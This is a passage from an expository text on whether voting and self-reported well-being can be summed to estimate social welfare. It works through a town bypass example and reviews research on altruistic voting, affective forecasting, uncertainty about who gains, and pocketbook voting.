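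The artisans cared about more than their own earnings and the average. In the first experiment, an artisan gave up 15 cents to raise the village average by one cent, which requires a γ of at least 0.94. In the second, the totals were equal, so a voter with any γ below 1 should have chosen the southern road, yet almost half the artisans did not. The artisans were probably also voting for equality, which the northern road offered in all three experiments. Such votes are poor evidence about a sum of well-being, though they may suit a planner who gives priority to the worst off.

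The balance between selfish and social motives also depends on how a researcher presents the choice. *The Role of Payoff Valence on Voting* (Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra, 2021) found that groups supported equal divisions more, and selfish ones less, when they were sharing gains than when they were sharing losses. A council might therefore get more public-spirited answers if it asks who should benefit from a new road than if it asks who should put up with the noise.

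Experiments also show that people will make some effort to inform themselves on behalf of a group. In *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018), groups of seven voted on which of two companies to hire. Everyone could earn €25 if the group chose the right one. Before voting, each member could buy a hint that was right 60% of the time. Participants bought more hints than they would have if they were purely self-interested, since a selfish member has good reason to leave the expense to others. They bought even more when they had signed a petition asking for the vote. If all seven buy and follow their hints, the majority is right 71% of the time.

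The hints were independent by design, however, whereas real voters often inform themselves from the same news.

### Judging the national economy

People can observe their own finances directly, but they learn about the national economy largely from what others report. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)* has figures on both from an annual survey of American adults. The first three columns show the percentages who said they were doing at least okay financially, who rated their local economy good or excellent, and who rated the national economy good or excellent. The last column shows the percentage who said they were worse off than a year earlier.

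| Year | Own finances at least okay | Local economy good or excellent | National economy good or excellent | Worse off than a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 74 | 57 | 41 | 15 |
| 2018 | 75 | 64 | 51 | 13 |
| 2019 | 75 | 63 | 50 | 14 |
| 2020 | 75 | 43 | 26 | 24 |
| 2021 | 78 | 48 | 24 | 20 |
| 2022 | 73 | 38 | 18 | 35 |
| 2023 | 72 | 42 | 22 | 31 |
| 2024 | 73 | 46 | 29 | 29 |
| 2025 | 73 | 45 | 26 | 28 |

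Between 2019 and 2025, the share of people who said they were doing at least okay fell by 2 percentage points, while the share who rated the local economy favourably fell by 18 points and the national economy by 24. People's judgments changed more for things they could see less of themselves. We would expect this pattern if the same gloomy news had misled many of them, but the ratings could also have fallen because the economy got worse.

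Official statistics support part of that explanation. In 2022, when the national rating was lowest, consumer prices rose by about 8%, compared with 1.8% in 2019, and median household income, adjusted for inflation, was nearly 5% below its 2019 level. But the national rating was higher in 2020, when unemployment averaged 8.1%, than in 2022, when it averaged 3.6%. By 2024, median income had returned to about its 2019 level, unemployment was 4.0% and inflation had slowed to about 3%, but only 29% of adults rated the economy good or excellent, compared with 50% in 2019. People may have been thinking of prices, which were still more than a fifth higher than in 2019.

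The question about people's own finances has the opposite weakness, since the answers hardly change when economic conditions do. In 2020, 14% of adults reported being laid off, yet the share who said they were doing at least okay did not change, perhaps because relief payments replaced much of the lost pay. In 2022 that share was only 2 points lower than in 2019, despite the fall in real incomes. "Doing okay" is a fairly low standard, and a household can lose a good deal of income and still meet it.

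The two questions also measure different things. One is about how a household is managing, while a rating of the economy may reflect prices, jobs, the direction of change and expectations for the future. When the Federal Reserve asked people how their own finances had changed, the answers moved much more, with the share who said they were worse off than a year earlier rising from 14% in 2019 to 35% in 2022. Over the nine years, that share has a correlation of −0.88 with the national rating, so the national ratings may have reflected real changes in people's lives.

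The year 2021 is harder to explain this way. More people were doing okay than in 2020 and fewer were worse off than a year earlier, but the national rating still fell slightly. People's behaviour also seems to follow their view of their own finances more closely than their view of the national economy. Axios' *Personal finance-economy sentiment gap widens* suggests this could help explain why consumers kept spending while other measures of their mood reached record lows.

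The national rating is a poor substitute for self-reports, because it fell by nearly half while the share of people doing at least okay barely changed. But this gap doesn't prove that people were wrong about the economy. A fairer test would be to ask people what percentage of Americans are doing at least okay, then compare the average answer with 73%.

### Biased beliefs about the economy

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters largely make the same mistakes about economics. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) compares how 1,510 Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions in a 1996 survey. The public was much more likely than the economists to blame economic problems on foreign aid, immigration and high profits. Caplan identifies four biases: people underrate the benefits of markets, underrate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, value jobs above what the jobs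 produce, and are too pessimistic about the economy.

Caplan's explanation is that a voter's false belief about policy does that voter almost no harm, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. He also thinks most voters try to do what is best for the country. This makes the problem worse, because voters with different private interests then support the same mistaken policy.

The argument depends on treating economists' answers as correct. Caplan adjusted for differences in income, job security and ideology, and much of the gap remained. But the adjustment cannot remove errors that economists pick up from their training. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *Democratic Reason* (2013), objects to using expert opinion as the standard of truth. The economist Donald Wittman argued in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995) that badly informed voters can take cues from parties and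 organisations that know more. This helps only if voters choose reliable sources, and many people who follow the same source will share its errors.

Caplan's biases also affect some of the judgments people make about themselves. A factory worker asked how a new tariff would affect them has to predict its effect on jobs and prices, and may make the same mistakes as someone asked about the whole country. Two years later, the worker needs much less economics to say whether they are better off. The advantage of asking people about themselves is therefore greatest for outcomes they have already experienced, although they may still be wrong about what caused a change.

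### Counting the same welfare twice

Even well-informed answers can give a wrong total if they mix people's own gains with concern for others. Suppose a proposal affects three neighbours. Ana would lose five units, while Ben and Cara would gain two each. Ben and Cara are close friends, so each includes the other's gain in their answer.

| | Own gain or loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −5 | −5 |
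| Ben | +2 | +4 |
| Cara | +2 | +4 |
| Total | −1 | +3 |

The proposal lowers welfare by one unit, but the answers add up to a gain of three because Ben's and Cara's gains each enter the sum twice. In general, the total weights each person's welfare by how many people care about it and how much, so popular people count for more than isolated people.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that this violates equal treatment. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He held that equal consideration requires respect for personal preferences only, and that counting external ones leads to double counting.

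External preferences can also be hostile. If Ben disliked Ana and counted her loss of five as a gain of five, this would cancel her own answer and remove her welfare from the total. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, discusses the extreme case of sadism. A theory based only on amounts of utility cannot distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging a sadist.

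Concern for others doesn't distort the total if everyone has the same degree of it for everyone. In Flanigan and colleagues' model, the answers add up to true social welfare whenever all voters have the same γ, because the weight they take off their own utility is added back through the average. The total goes wrong when some people are more public-spirited than others, because the most public-spirited people then have the least influence on it. If Ana reports the average effect on the three neighbours, which is −⅓, while Ben and Cara report only their own gains, the answers add up to about +3.7.

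One might reply that sympathy is part of well-being. If Cara's good fortune makes Ben happier, an estimate of total happiness should include that. The economist Michael Hanemann has similarly argued that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. The mistake in the example is clearest if Ben's answer expresses approval of Cara's gain rather than an effect on him.

Bergstrom (2006), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, argues that only private values should be added up, even when people care about each other, as long as they respect each other's preferences. In the example from the 2004 draft, Alice and Bob consider renting a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study of her own, and Bob would pay $100 for a lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have the room they want. With these sympathetic values included, the total is $300, so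 the flat seems worth the rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them. Both are $25 worse off, and each is also sorry about the other's loss.

The sum of $300 includes the pleasure each takes in the other's new room but leaves out the regret each feels about the other's share of the rent. If both are included, Alice and Bob should take the flat only if it costs less than $200, the sum of their private values. Bergstrom proves more generally that if the private values add up to more than the cost, some way of sharing the cost makes everyone better off. Such a way can also exist when the private values do not exceed the cost, because people may gladly accept a private loss for the sake of someone they care about. As with the street lamp, willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of well-being.

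Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest, whose respondents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Adding up the statewide amounts would give a far higher total than adding up the private ones.

Bergstrom therefore suggests asking people what they would pay for only the benefits they themselves would receive. This is harder to do for things that people value without using. Someone may care about the survival of the whooping crane without expecting to see one, and it is unclear how much of that value is private.

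## Whether people judge their own outcomes correctly

Even residents who count only their own gains and losses may misjudge them, and their mistakes depend partly on when they answer. Before the bypass opens, the council can ask residents to predict how it will affect them. After it opens, the council can ask them to report its current effects and, some years later, to recall its past effects.

To forecast how a new road will affect them, residents have to guess how much traffic will pass their windows and how much they will mind it once they are used to it. When they report on their lives beside the road, they no longer have to guess these things, but they still have to estimate what life would be like without it, because the road's effect is the difference between life with it and life without it. A man may know that he sleeps badly beside the new road, but he has to estimate how he would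 sleep if the council had never built it. Looking back, residents can compare the old street with the new one, as long as they remember the old one correctly.

In *Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2020) compared how people expected to feel, how they reported feeling at the time, and how they later remembered feeling. Three weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, 957 participants predicted how happy, angry and scared they would feel a few days after the election if Donald Trump won. They reported their feelings about two days after the election and recalled those feelings three weeks after the election. On a combined scale from −8 to 8, predictions differed from the reported feelings by an average of 1.89 points, and memories by 1.31.

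Participants nevertheless thought their predictions were more accurate than their memories. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy, at 0.10 for predictions and 0.17 for memories, so an organiser would gain very little by giving confident answers more weight.

Averaging removed much of the error in the predictions. The typical participant was off by nearly two points, but the average prediction was only 0.73 points too negative. Some of the errors were probably random. Others may have cancelled because Trump's supporters expected too much joy and his opponents expected too much distress. Seven in ten participants thought his victory was bad for the country, so exaggerated distress would have outweighed exaggerated joy.

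People misremember past feelings because they reconstruct them partly from what they think now. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier study in which students rated their anxiety just before an exam and recalled it a week later. Those who had since learned that they did well underestimated how anxious they had been, while those who had done badly overestimated it. Residents who have come to like the bypass may likewise forget how much its construction upset them. Everyone on a street that benefited has the same reason to forget, so pooling their judgments probably won't remove this error.

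### Forecasts of one's own feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which people overestimated their future feelings by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The two usual explanations are that people thinking about an event forget how many other things will occupy them when it comes, and that they underestimate how quickly they will get used to it.

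Part of the overestimate comes from the way researchers ask. In a typical study, they ask academics to imagine being refused a permanent post and predict how happy they will be in general a year later. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that many people may misread this question as asking how they will feel when they think about the refusal. A year later, the researchers ask only how happy the academics are these days, so the two answers concern different things. A council would make the same mistake if it described the bypass, asked residents how satisfied they would be, and later asked about their satisfaction without mentioning the road.

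Lench and colleagues therefore asked about several aspects of emotion separately. In one study, 643 students forecast how they would feel two days after learning an exam grade. In another, 706 people forecast how they would feel if Trump won the 2016 election, both during the week of the election and three weeks later. The table shows how far the forecasts exceeded the feelings people later reported. The scales ran from 1 to 9, except for the election questions about frequency and mood, which ran from 1 to 11.

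| What people forecast | Exam grade | 2016 election |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly they would feel about the result | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| How often they would feel that way | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| The effect on their overall mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| How they would feel in general (the usual question) | 2.02 | 1.62 |

People were good at predicting how strongly they would feel, particularly about the election. But an estimate of welfare also depends on how much of the time they feel that way. Someone near the new route may correctly predict how furious they will be when a lorry wakes the baby, but overestimate how much of the day they will spend furious. People's overestimate of the election's effect on their mood also grew, from 0.84 points in the first week to 1.76 points three weeks later.

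The errors seem to be smaller for ordinary events. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* followed 209 people for a week and 69 others for two weeks. They could predict which days or events would make them feel better or worse than usual, though they sometimes made small errors about how good or bad they would feel. That is enough for a yes-or-no vote, where people only need to know whether they will gain or lose.

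An organiser can't reduce every forecast by a standard amount, because people sometimes underestimate their reactions. Lench and colleagues mention research in which people enjoyed meeting a stranger more than they had expected. Some reactions also last. Stavrova and colleagues (*Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, 2026) questioned 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the election to 16 weeks after it. Democratic supporters' well-being fell when the results came in and stayed lower for up to four months, while Republican supporters' well-being rose. Earlier studies of elections in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain had found no significant change on either side.

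Democratic supporters also became less optimistic, felt less in control of their lives and trusted institutions less, while Republican supporters changed in the opposite direction. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examines whether people can foresee such changes in how they view themselves and the world, as well as their emotional reactions. These changes could affect any survey about a government's policies, because if a party's supporters all become gloomier when it loses power, they may all underrate what a new policy does for them.

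### Getting used to a change

Experiments on forecasting usually cover days or weeks, but a road lasts for decades. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) examines five-year forecasts in a German survey that questions the same people every year. Between 1991 and 2004, participants rated their current satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted what it would be in five years. The questions did not mention any particular event, so they did not draw people's attention to one.

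Odermatt and Stutzer compared people's predictions of their future satisfaction, made soon after a major event, with the same people's satisfaction ratings five years later. They measured changes within each person so that habitual optimists would not distort the comparison. Newly widowed people underestimated their later satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points. People who had lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, while newly married people were too optimistic. The version published in 2019 adds separation and divorce and again reports systematic errors.

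Some widowed people might have been too pessimistic because they did not expect to find a new partner. To check, Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people whose situation stayed the same for five years. Those who remained widowed, disabled or married made errors of similar size in the same direction, which suggests they had not foreseen how much they would adapt. The result differed for people who remained unemployed, and other research has found that people adapt to unemployment only to a limited extent.

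People who had already been through the same event (those who remarried or lost a job more than once) tended to make smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Odermatt and Stutzer's model of this error can be simplified for someone whose circumstances don't change:

**predicted feeling = (1 − α) × later feeling + α × present feeling**

People foresee their adaptation completely when α is 0 and expect to go on feeling as they do now when α is 1. The size of their error is α times the difference between their present and later feelings, so people who will adapt most make the largest errors.

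This can distort a total if one side adapts more than the other. Suppose each of the forty residents near the new route loses three units of well-being a year for the first two years, then gets used to the noise and loses one unit a year. Each of the sixty on the main road gains one unit every year. If α is 0.5, each of the forty will predict a long-run loss of two units a year. The predictions add up to 60 − 80 = −20 units a year, but the true long-run effect is 60 − 40 = +20.

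This error would affect the weighted majority rule, which uses the size of people's predictions, but not a plain vote, because everyone correctly predicts whether they will gain or lose. If both sides exaggerated by the same factor, the total would be too large but would still have the right sign.

The council shouldn't use only the long-run figure either, because the first two years are also part of people's lives. The town loses 60 units in each of those years and then gains 20 units a year, so the road takes eight years to make up for its early harm. The council would miss this if it asked people only about life in five years' time.

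### When people do not know who will gain

A vote can also go wrong when nobody's forecast is biased. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that a majority may reject a change that would benefit a majority, because some of those who would benefit cannot tell in advance that they will.

Suppose 40 of the town's 100 residents know they will gain 10 units from a new traffic scheme. The other 60 live in side streets, where 20 people will gain 10 units and 40 will lose 6. None of them knows which group they will be in. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 10 and a two in three chance of losing 6, so the expected result is (20 × 10 − 40 × 6)/60, a loss of about 0.67 units. All 60 vote no, and the scheme fails by 60 to 40. Yet it would have benefited 60 of the 100 residents and raised total welfare by 400 + 200 − 240 = 360 units.

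The side-street residents reason correctly, and they need not dislike risk. But the 20 who would have gained all vote against their own interest for the same reason, so their errors do not cancel. This resembles the earlier cases in which a well-informed minority defeats a less informed majority, except that here everyone's beliefs fit the evidence they have.

Asking people how much they expect to gain or lose solves the problem. The 40 would each report 10 units and the 60 would each report −0.67, giving the correct total of 400 − 40 = 360. The weighted majority rule would therefore approve the scheme by 400 votes to 40. However, exaggeration can distort a sum of forecasts, while a plain vote can go wrong when people are uncertain who will gain.

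If the 40 didn't know their own outcomes either, each of the 100 residents would expect the average effect, a gain of 3.6 units, and they would approve the scheme unanimously. A vote would also succeed if everyone knew their own outcome, so it fails because only some residents do.

Fernandez and Rodrik mainly apply their model to trade reform. Workers in the model can move to an industry that grows when tariffs fall, but they must pay for training before they find out how costly the move will be for them. Fernandez and Rodrik think this uncertainty helps explain events in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened those economies to trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy. This pattern fits the model, but it could also have arisen because the firms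 that lost had closed and could no longer complain.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to approve a change that most of them later regret. In an example from Fernandez and Rodrik, scaled here to 100 people, ten people know they will gain 30 units. Among the other 90, 20 will gain 30 and 70 will lose 6.7, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects a gain of about 1.5 units, so everyone votes yes. Once people know how they fared, 70 of the 100 would vote to repeal the change.

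Fernandez and Rodrik point out that this creates a bias towards the status quo. Voters can repeal a change that turns out to be unpopular, but they don't learn how a change they rejected would have turned out. In this example, though, the repeal would reduce social welfare, because the gains add up to 900 units and the losses to 469. People would have learned their own interests from experience, but the plain vote would have become a worse guide to total welfare.

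A later comment with the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that reforms may last longer than this suggests. People move into the activities that a reform rewards, then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand had they been fully informed. A reform's popularity after it is adopted is therefore imperfect evidence that it was beneficial. A family that bought a house on the main road after the bypass made it quieter would lose if the bypass closed, whether or not the town gained by building it.

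The prediction about rejected reforms has some laboratory support. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui reported in 2005 that uncertainty about who would gain made participants less likely to pass a reform, even when voting was costly.

### Suspicion of other people's support

In the traffic example, the people who voted no expected a small loss. But *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows that voters may reject a policy even when nearly all of them expect to gain from it, because each worries about what the others know.

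In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a policy that will give two of them a gain of 2 and the third a loss of 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so each has an expected gain of a third of a unit. Each voter independently has a small chance of having privately learned how the policy would affect her. Informed voters vote in their own interest. Suppose uninformed voters vote no.

Ann, who is uninformed, knows that her vote matters only if Bella and Carol disagree. In that case, the yes voter must have learned that she would gain, while the no voter most likely knows nothing, like Ann. That leaves one gain and one loss between Ann and the no voter, which reduces Ann's chance of gaining from two thirds to about a half. Her expected result is now ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, so she votes no. Bella and Carol reason the same way if they are uninformed, so only people who have learned that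 they would gain vote yes, as Ann assumed.

Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of being informed. If uninformed voters expect one another to vote no, voting no is their best choice, and the policy passes only when both of the people who would gain have found out, which happens 1% of the time. If uninformed voters all expect one another to vote yes, voting yes is their best choice, and the policy usually passes.

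Other people's support is a bad sign for Ann because the number of gainers is fixed, so another person's gain makes hers less likely. When voters are unsure whether a policy will help many people or few, one person's good news can instead be a good sign for others, because it suggests that the policy helps many. Ali and colleagues prove that if private information is rare, the better policy almost certainly wins whenever this second effect is at least as strong as the first. When the first effect is stronger, the worse policy can win. This is more likely when the losers' losses are large relative to the winners' gains.

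Ordinary voters may not calculate what a tied vote would imply, but an experiment that Ali and colleagues ran with Chloe Tergiman in 2021 suggests that people can be suspicious without doing so. In theory, people should distrust better-informed partners whose interests conflict with theirs, and participants did. But they also failed to trust partners who wanted the same thing, which the theory doesn't justify. Real suspicion may therefore be more widespread than the model implies.

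The model also implies that a council should publish news about the total effect, such as how many households will have a quieter street, because such news cannot cause this problem. News about who will benefit first can cause it. If residents of the side streets hear only that the main road will gain, they may conclude that they will be worse off as a result.

### When a benefit feels like a failure

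People can misjudge an outcome even after they have experienced it. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this in introductory physics classes at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two halves. For one topic, one half listened to a polished lecture while the other worked through problems in small groups with an instructor's help. The two halves swapped methods for the next topic. Both versions of each class covered the same material, and afterwards every student took a test and rated how much they felt they had learned.

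Students scored higher on the test after working through problems than after lectures, but felt that they had learned less, both by about half a standard deviation. If the department had asked them which kind of class taught them more, and added up the answers, it would have chosen the lectures.

Deslauriers and colleagues argue that students misjudge their learning because a fluent lecture makes them feel they understand, while the effort of solving problems makes them notice what they don't know. Beginners have little else to judge by, because it takes some knowledge of physics to tell how much physics one has learned. Most students feel the same effort, so most make the same error.

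Students took the test straight after class, so it does not measure how much they remembered a year later. A student who disliked the problem class still had a worse hour, and an estimate of well-being should count that. The students' mistake was about how much they had learned, a benefit they could not observe directly. People who rate an AI system's answer as soon as they read it may be in a similar position.

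### Checking the answers

The simplest check is to ask the same people again later. A council could record each resident's forecast, then ask about the same effect one, three and five years after the bypass opens. The questions should match and cover both how often people notice the noise and how much it bothers them. Questioning similar residents in a town without a new road also helps. If satisfaction falls by half a point in both towns, the bypass probably isn't the reason.

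When part of the outcome can be measured, the council can compare people's answers with the measurement. Suppose noise fell by five decibels at houses on the main road and rose by five decibels at houses near the new route. If the first group reports a gain of one unit and the second a loss of three, the second group may be exaggerating, or an increase in noise may harm people more than an equal decrease helps them. Meter readings cannot show which explanation is right, but they can show that residents are wrong if they say the noise has doubled when it has hardly changed.

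The council should calculate the errors separately for people who gained and people who lost. Suppose the sixty who gained forecast an average gain of 1 unit and later report 0.9, while the forty who lost forecast an average loss of 2 units and later report a loss of 1. The forecasts add up to −20 units and the later reports to +14. The town's average forecast was therefore 0.34 units too low, but that figure doesn't show that the people who lost were wrong by 1 unit on average and the people who gained by only 0.1. Before building its next road, the council would have good reason to ask whether people near the route were overestimating their losses again.

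Small samples make this comparison unreliable. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 units, the difference between the average errors of two random samples of 50 people has a standard error of 0.4. The 1.1-unit difference in the example would probably be detectable with samples of that size. With 10 people in each sample, the standard error would be 0.9, and a difference of 1.1 could easily be due to chance.

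None of these checks is possible if voters reject the change at the start. A trial before the vote can solve this problem, as with Stockholm's congestion tax. After a year of the traffic scheme, the 20 people in the side streets who gained would know they had gained, and the vote would change from 60–40 against to 60–40 in favour. But a year may be too short for residents to get used to new noise, so a weighted vote at the end of the trial would still tend to overstate how much the losers will mind in the long run.

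## Whether personal gains and losses are credited to the right cause: evidence from pocketbook voting

A year after the new bypass opens, residents may know exactly how well they are doing without knowing why. Suppose again that sixty residents each gain one unit from the road and forty each lose one, so it adds 20 units to the town's welfare. That same year, a factory closes for unrelated reasons, and thirty residents lose two units each, 18 of them among the sixty and 12 among the forty. If the council asks how people's lives have changed since the bypass opened, and everyone answers correctly, the answers add up to 20 − 60 = −40 units. If residents vote on the road according to whether they are better off than a year ago, the 18 join the forty in voting against it, and it loses by 58 to 42.

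The mistake here is to treat a change in people's lives as the effect of the road, even though everyone has judged their own well-being correctly. Political scientists have studied this mistake mainly through *pocketbook voting*, in which people reward or punish a government for changes in their own finances. Most of the evidence therefore concerns money, which is easier to measure than well-being.

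### Splitting a change in income

The political scientist Gerald Kramer gave the clearest account of the problem. Kramer (1981), in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1983, treats each person's change in income as a sum:

**total change = part due to the government + part due to everything else**

"Everything else" includes promotions, retirement, inheritances, house fires and bad weather for farmers. For most people it is by far the larger part, and it varies widely from person to person.

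Suppose a government's policies raise everybody's yearly income by £200, while other causes raise or lower it by amounts that average zero and have a standard deviation of £4,000. Any difference between two voters' income changes comes entirely from personal causes, because both received the £200. A survey that compares people whose incomes rose with people whose incomes fell is therefore mostly comparing people whose personal circumstances changed in different ways, such as those who were promoted and those who retired.

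In an average over 2,000 people, however, the personal parts largely cancel. The average change has a standard error of 4,000/√2,000, or about £89, so it will usually fall between £20 and £380. This shows that the common part is probably positive. With 20,000 people, the standard error drops to £28.

A vote can pool the same information. If the personal changes follow a bell curve, about 52% of people end up with higher incomes and 48% with lower ones. A voter who asks only "am I better off?" judges the government hardly more reliably than a coin flip would. But if all 2,000 people vote that way, the government wins about 96% of the time. Condorcet's result applies here too, except that the errors come from personal luck rather than mistaken judgment.

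If a world recession also takes £500 from everyone, the average change becomes −£300, and asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of that figure. About 47% of voters are better off, so a government that helped every voter is almost certain to lose. The recession acts as a shared error because it affects everyone but is not the government's doing.

Kramer was aware of this and gave the example of the oil shocks that followed decisions by OPEC, the exporters' cartel. He argued that such shocks do limited damage to studies covering many elections. If they are unrelated to what governments do, and vary as much from one election to the next as government-induced changes do, a study of average incomes and votes will find half the true response to those changes. A researcher can tolerate that error, but a voter or a council has only one year's results and can't tell a good policy in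 a bad year from a bad policy.

The error is worse when governments act to counter recessions. If the £200 came from a spending programme meant to soften the recession, the government helped people most in the year when they had most reason to feel poorer.

### Own finances or the national economy

Kramer was responding to a puzzle in the survey evidence. *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (Kinder and Kiewiet 1979) used surveys of American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976 and found that people who were unhappy with their finances, or who had recently suffered from unemployment, showed little inclination to punish the governing party's candidates. This was puzzling because studies of national statistics had found that governing parties did better when incomes rose, and many people assumed that voters were responding to their own finances. In the surveys, votes followed judgments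 about business conditions and, more strongly, about which party would manage the economy better. These judgments had little to do with private hardship. This is sociotropic voting in the usual sense, meaning voting based on the national economy.

Voting on the national economy need not be unselfish. Linn, Nagler and Morales (2010), in *Economics, Elections, and Voting Behavior*, point out that Kinder and Kiewiet did not claim to have separated self-interest from altruism. A selfish voter may reasonably think that the national economy is better evidence of what a government will do for them than their own finances last year. Linn and colleagues quote an example from Kiewiet and Rivers, who asked whether someone who inherits money from a distant relative credits the president.

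This kind of self-interest is a problem for anyone who wants to add up votes as reports of private gains. In the example without the recession, suppose everyone learns that average income rose by £200 and votes on that figure. The government wins unanimously, although 48% of voters have lower incomes than before. Because everyone voted on the same statistic, we can't tell from the result how many people gained or how much.

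Kramer's reply was that the surveys could not show what voters were doing. He worked through a case in which every voter responds only to the part of their own income that the government caused, and a gain of one percent moves a vote by half a point on a scale from 0 to 100. He assumed that government policy accounts for a tenth of the variation in income changes between people. A survey at one election would then find a response of

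**0.05 + 5 × r,**

where r is the correlation between people's income changes and their loyalty to the governing party. The true response of 0.5 has shrunk to 0.05, and the rest is an accident of who did well that year. Even if r never goes beyond 0.05 in either direction, the survey could report anything from −0.20 to +0.30. The correlation probably also changes sign over time. Kramer thought that booms tended to help low earners, who leaned Democratic, and that recessions did the reverse. So a boom under a Democratic president would exaggerate the link between income and votes, and a boom under a Republican would hide it.

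The evidence for sociotropic voting has a related weakness. Voters in any one election are all rating the same national economy, so differences in their ratings come from the voters. If people rate the economy more highly because they support the government, their ratings will predict their votes even if nobody bases their vote on the national economy.

Many later surveys found the same pattern as Kinder and Kiewiet. Budi (2024), in *How Should Individual-Level Economic Voting Studies Measure Perceptions?*, pooled 100 estimates from 32 articles. A better opinion of the recent national economy multiplied the odds of voting for the government by about 1.35 on average, and a better opinion of one's own recent finances by about 1.16, though the confidence intervals overlap. Nearly all such studies relate votes to what respondents say about the economy, so they may share the bias that Kramer described,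 which averaging their estimates would not remove.

### What Swedish tax records added

Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, used better data and reached a different conclusion. They linked a survey on the 2010 Swedish election to respondents' tax records, which gave each household's exact disposable income in every year of the government's term. From the survey answers alone, Swedes, like voters elsewhere, seemed to vote on the national economy and hardly at all on their own finances.

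They then used the records to predict how each person would answer the question about their own finances, and related votes to these predictions instead of the actual answers. The predictions reflect real income but leave out other influences on the answer, such as a bad mood or a careless choice on a five-point scale. Measured this way, people's own finances mattered as much as the national economy. The earlier surveys apparently missed pocketbook voting because the answers about personal finances contained so much random error.

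Healy and colleagues also found that government supporters gave more positive answers than other people with the same income changes. This partisan bias was about twice as large in answers about the national economy as in answers about their own finances. This is a reason to ask people about their own finances instead, although those answers are still biased.

Household income in the tax records reflects both government policy and other causes, so the finding shows that people vote on their finances but not that they credit the right cause. The timing of the income changes is more informative. The governing Alliance, a coalition of four centre-right parties, cut taxes on earnings in its first year, and the world recession arrived in its second and third. Votes in 2010 followed income changes in the first year much more closely than changes in the later years. People who gained most at first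 also tended to lose more afterwards, and they seem to have rewarded the gain without punishing the loss. Healy and colleagues conclude that Swedes credited the government for its tax cut and did not blame it for the recession.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one election and one well-known policy. The people who gained most from the tax cut might have been Alliance supporters who would have voted for the party anyway. Healy and colleagues think this is unlikely because the cut mainly helped workers on low and middle incomes, and because the pattern remained, though somewhat weaker, after they controlled for how people had voted in 2006. The Alliance also campaigned hard on its economic record. Voters may correctly credit a government for a tax cut it has spent four years reminding them of, but fail to notice a less publicized change, such as one to the rules for housing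 benefit.

### Whether people can tell which changes came from government

A British survey that questioned the same people every year offered a more direct test, because it asked anyone who said they were better or worse off than a year before to explain why. Tilley, Neundorf and Hobolt used its data from 1991 to 2008 in *When the Pound in People's Pocket Matters* (2018), and sorted the explanations into categories such as earnings, expenses and government benefits.

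Changes in benefits had the largest effects on support for the government. Under the Conservative government of the 1990s, about 73% of its supporters whose benefits had fallen still supported it a year later, compared with 84% of those whose benefits had risen. The difference was much smaller when supporters were grouped by whether they felt worse or better off for any reason: 80% of those who felt worse off still supported it, compared with 83% of those who felt better off. Tilley and colleagues conclude that people respond more to changes they can attribute to the government.

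The estimates support this more strongly in some cases than in others. Under Labour, higher benefits clearly increased support for the government, while higher earnings made no difference. But few people reported lower benefits, and for both governments the difference between the effects of lower benefits and lower earnings is small enough that it could be due to chance.

People's own explanations may also be wrong or reflect their politics. Even when somebody correctly says their benefits went up, the government may not have changed anything. For example, a couple who have a second child receive more child benefit under the same rules.

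*Is Pocketbook Voting Sensitive to Policy?* (Dausgaard, 2025) avoids both difficulties by calculating the effect of policy instead of asking people about it. The data come from the successor to the same survey and cover around 40,000 British households between 2010 and 2019. For each year, a computer model of the tax and benefit system calculates each household's disposable income under that year's rules and again under the previous year's.

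Suppose a woman's salary rises this year from £20,000 to £22,000, and her take-home pay rises from £17,000 to £18,700. Under last year's rules, she would have taken home £18,400 on her new salary. Her pay rise therefore accounts for £1,400 of her £1,700 gain, and policy accounts for the other £300. She can see the £1,700 on her payslips, but to find the £300 she would have to work out what last year's rules would have left her.

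Policy changes accounted for a small part of the change in most households' incomes. The median share was 16%, and policy outweighed everything else in only about 24% of cases. Benefits were cut and taxes changed a lot during this decade, so the share is probably lower when policy changes less.

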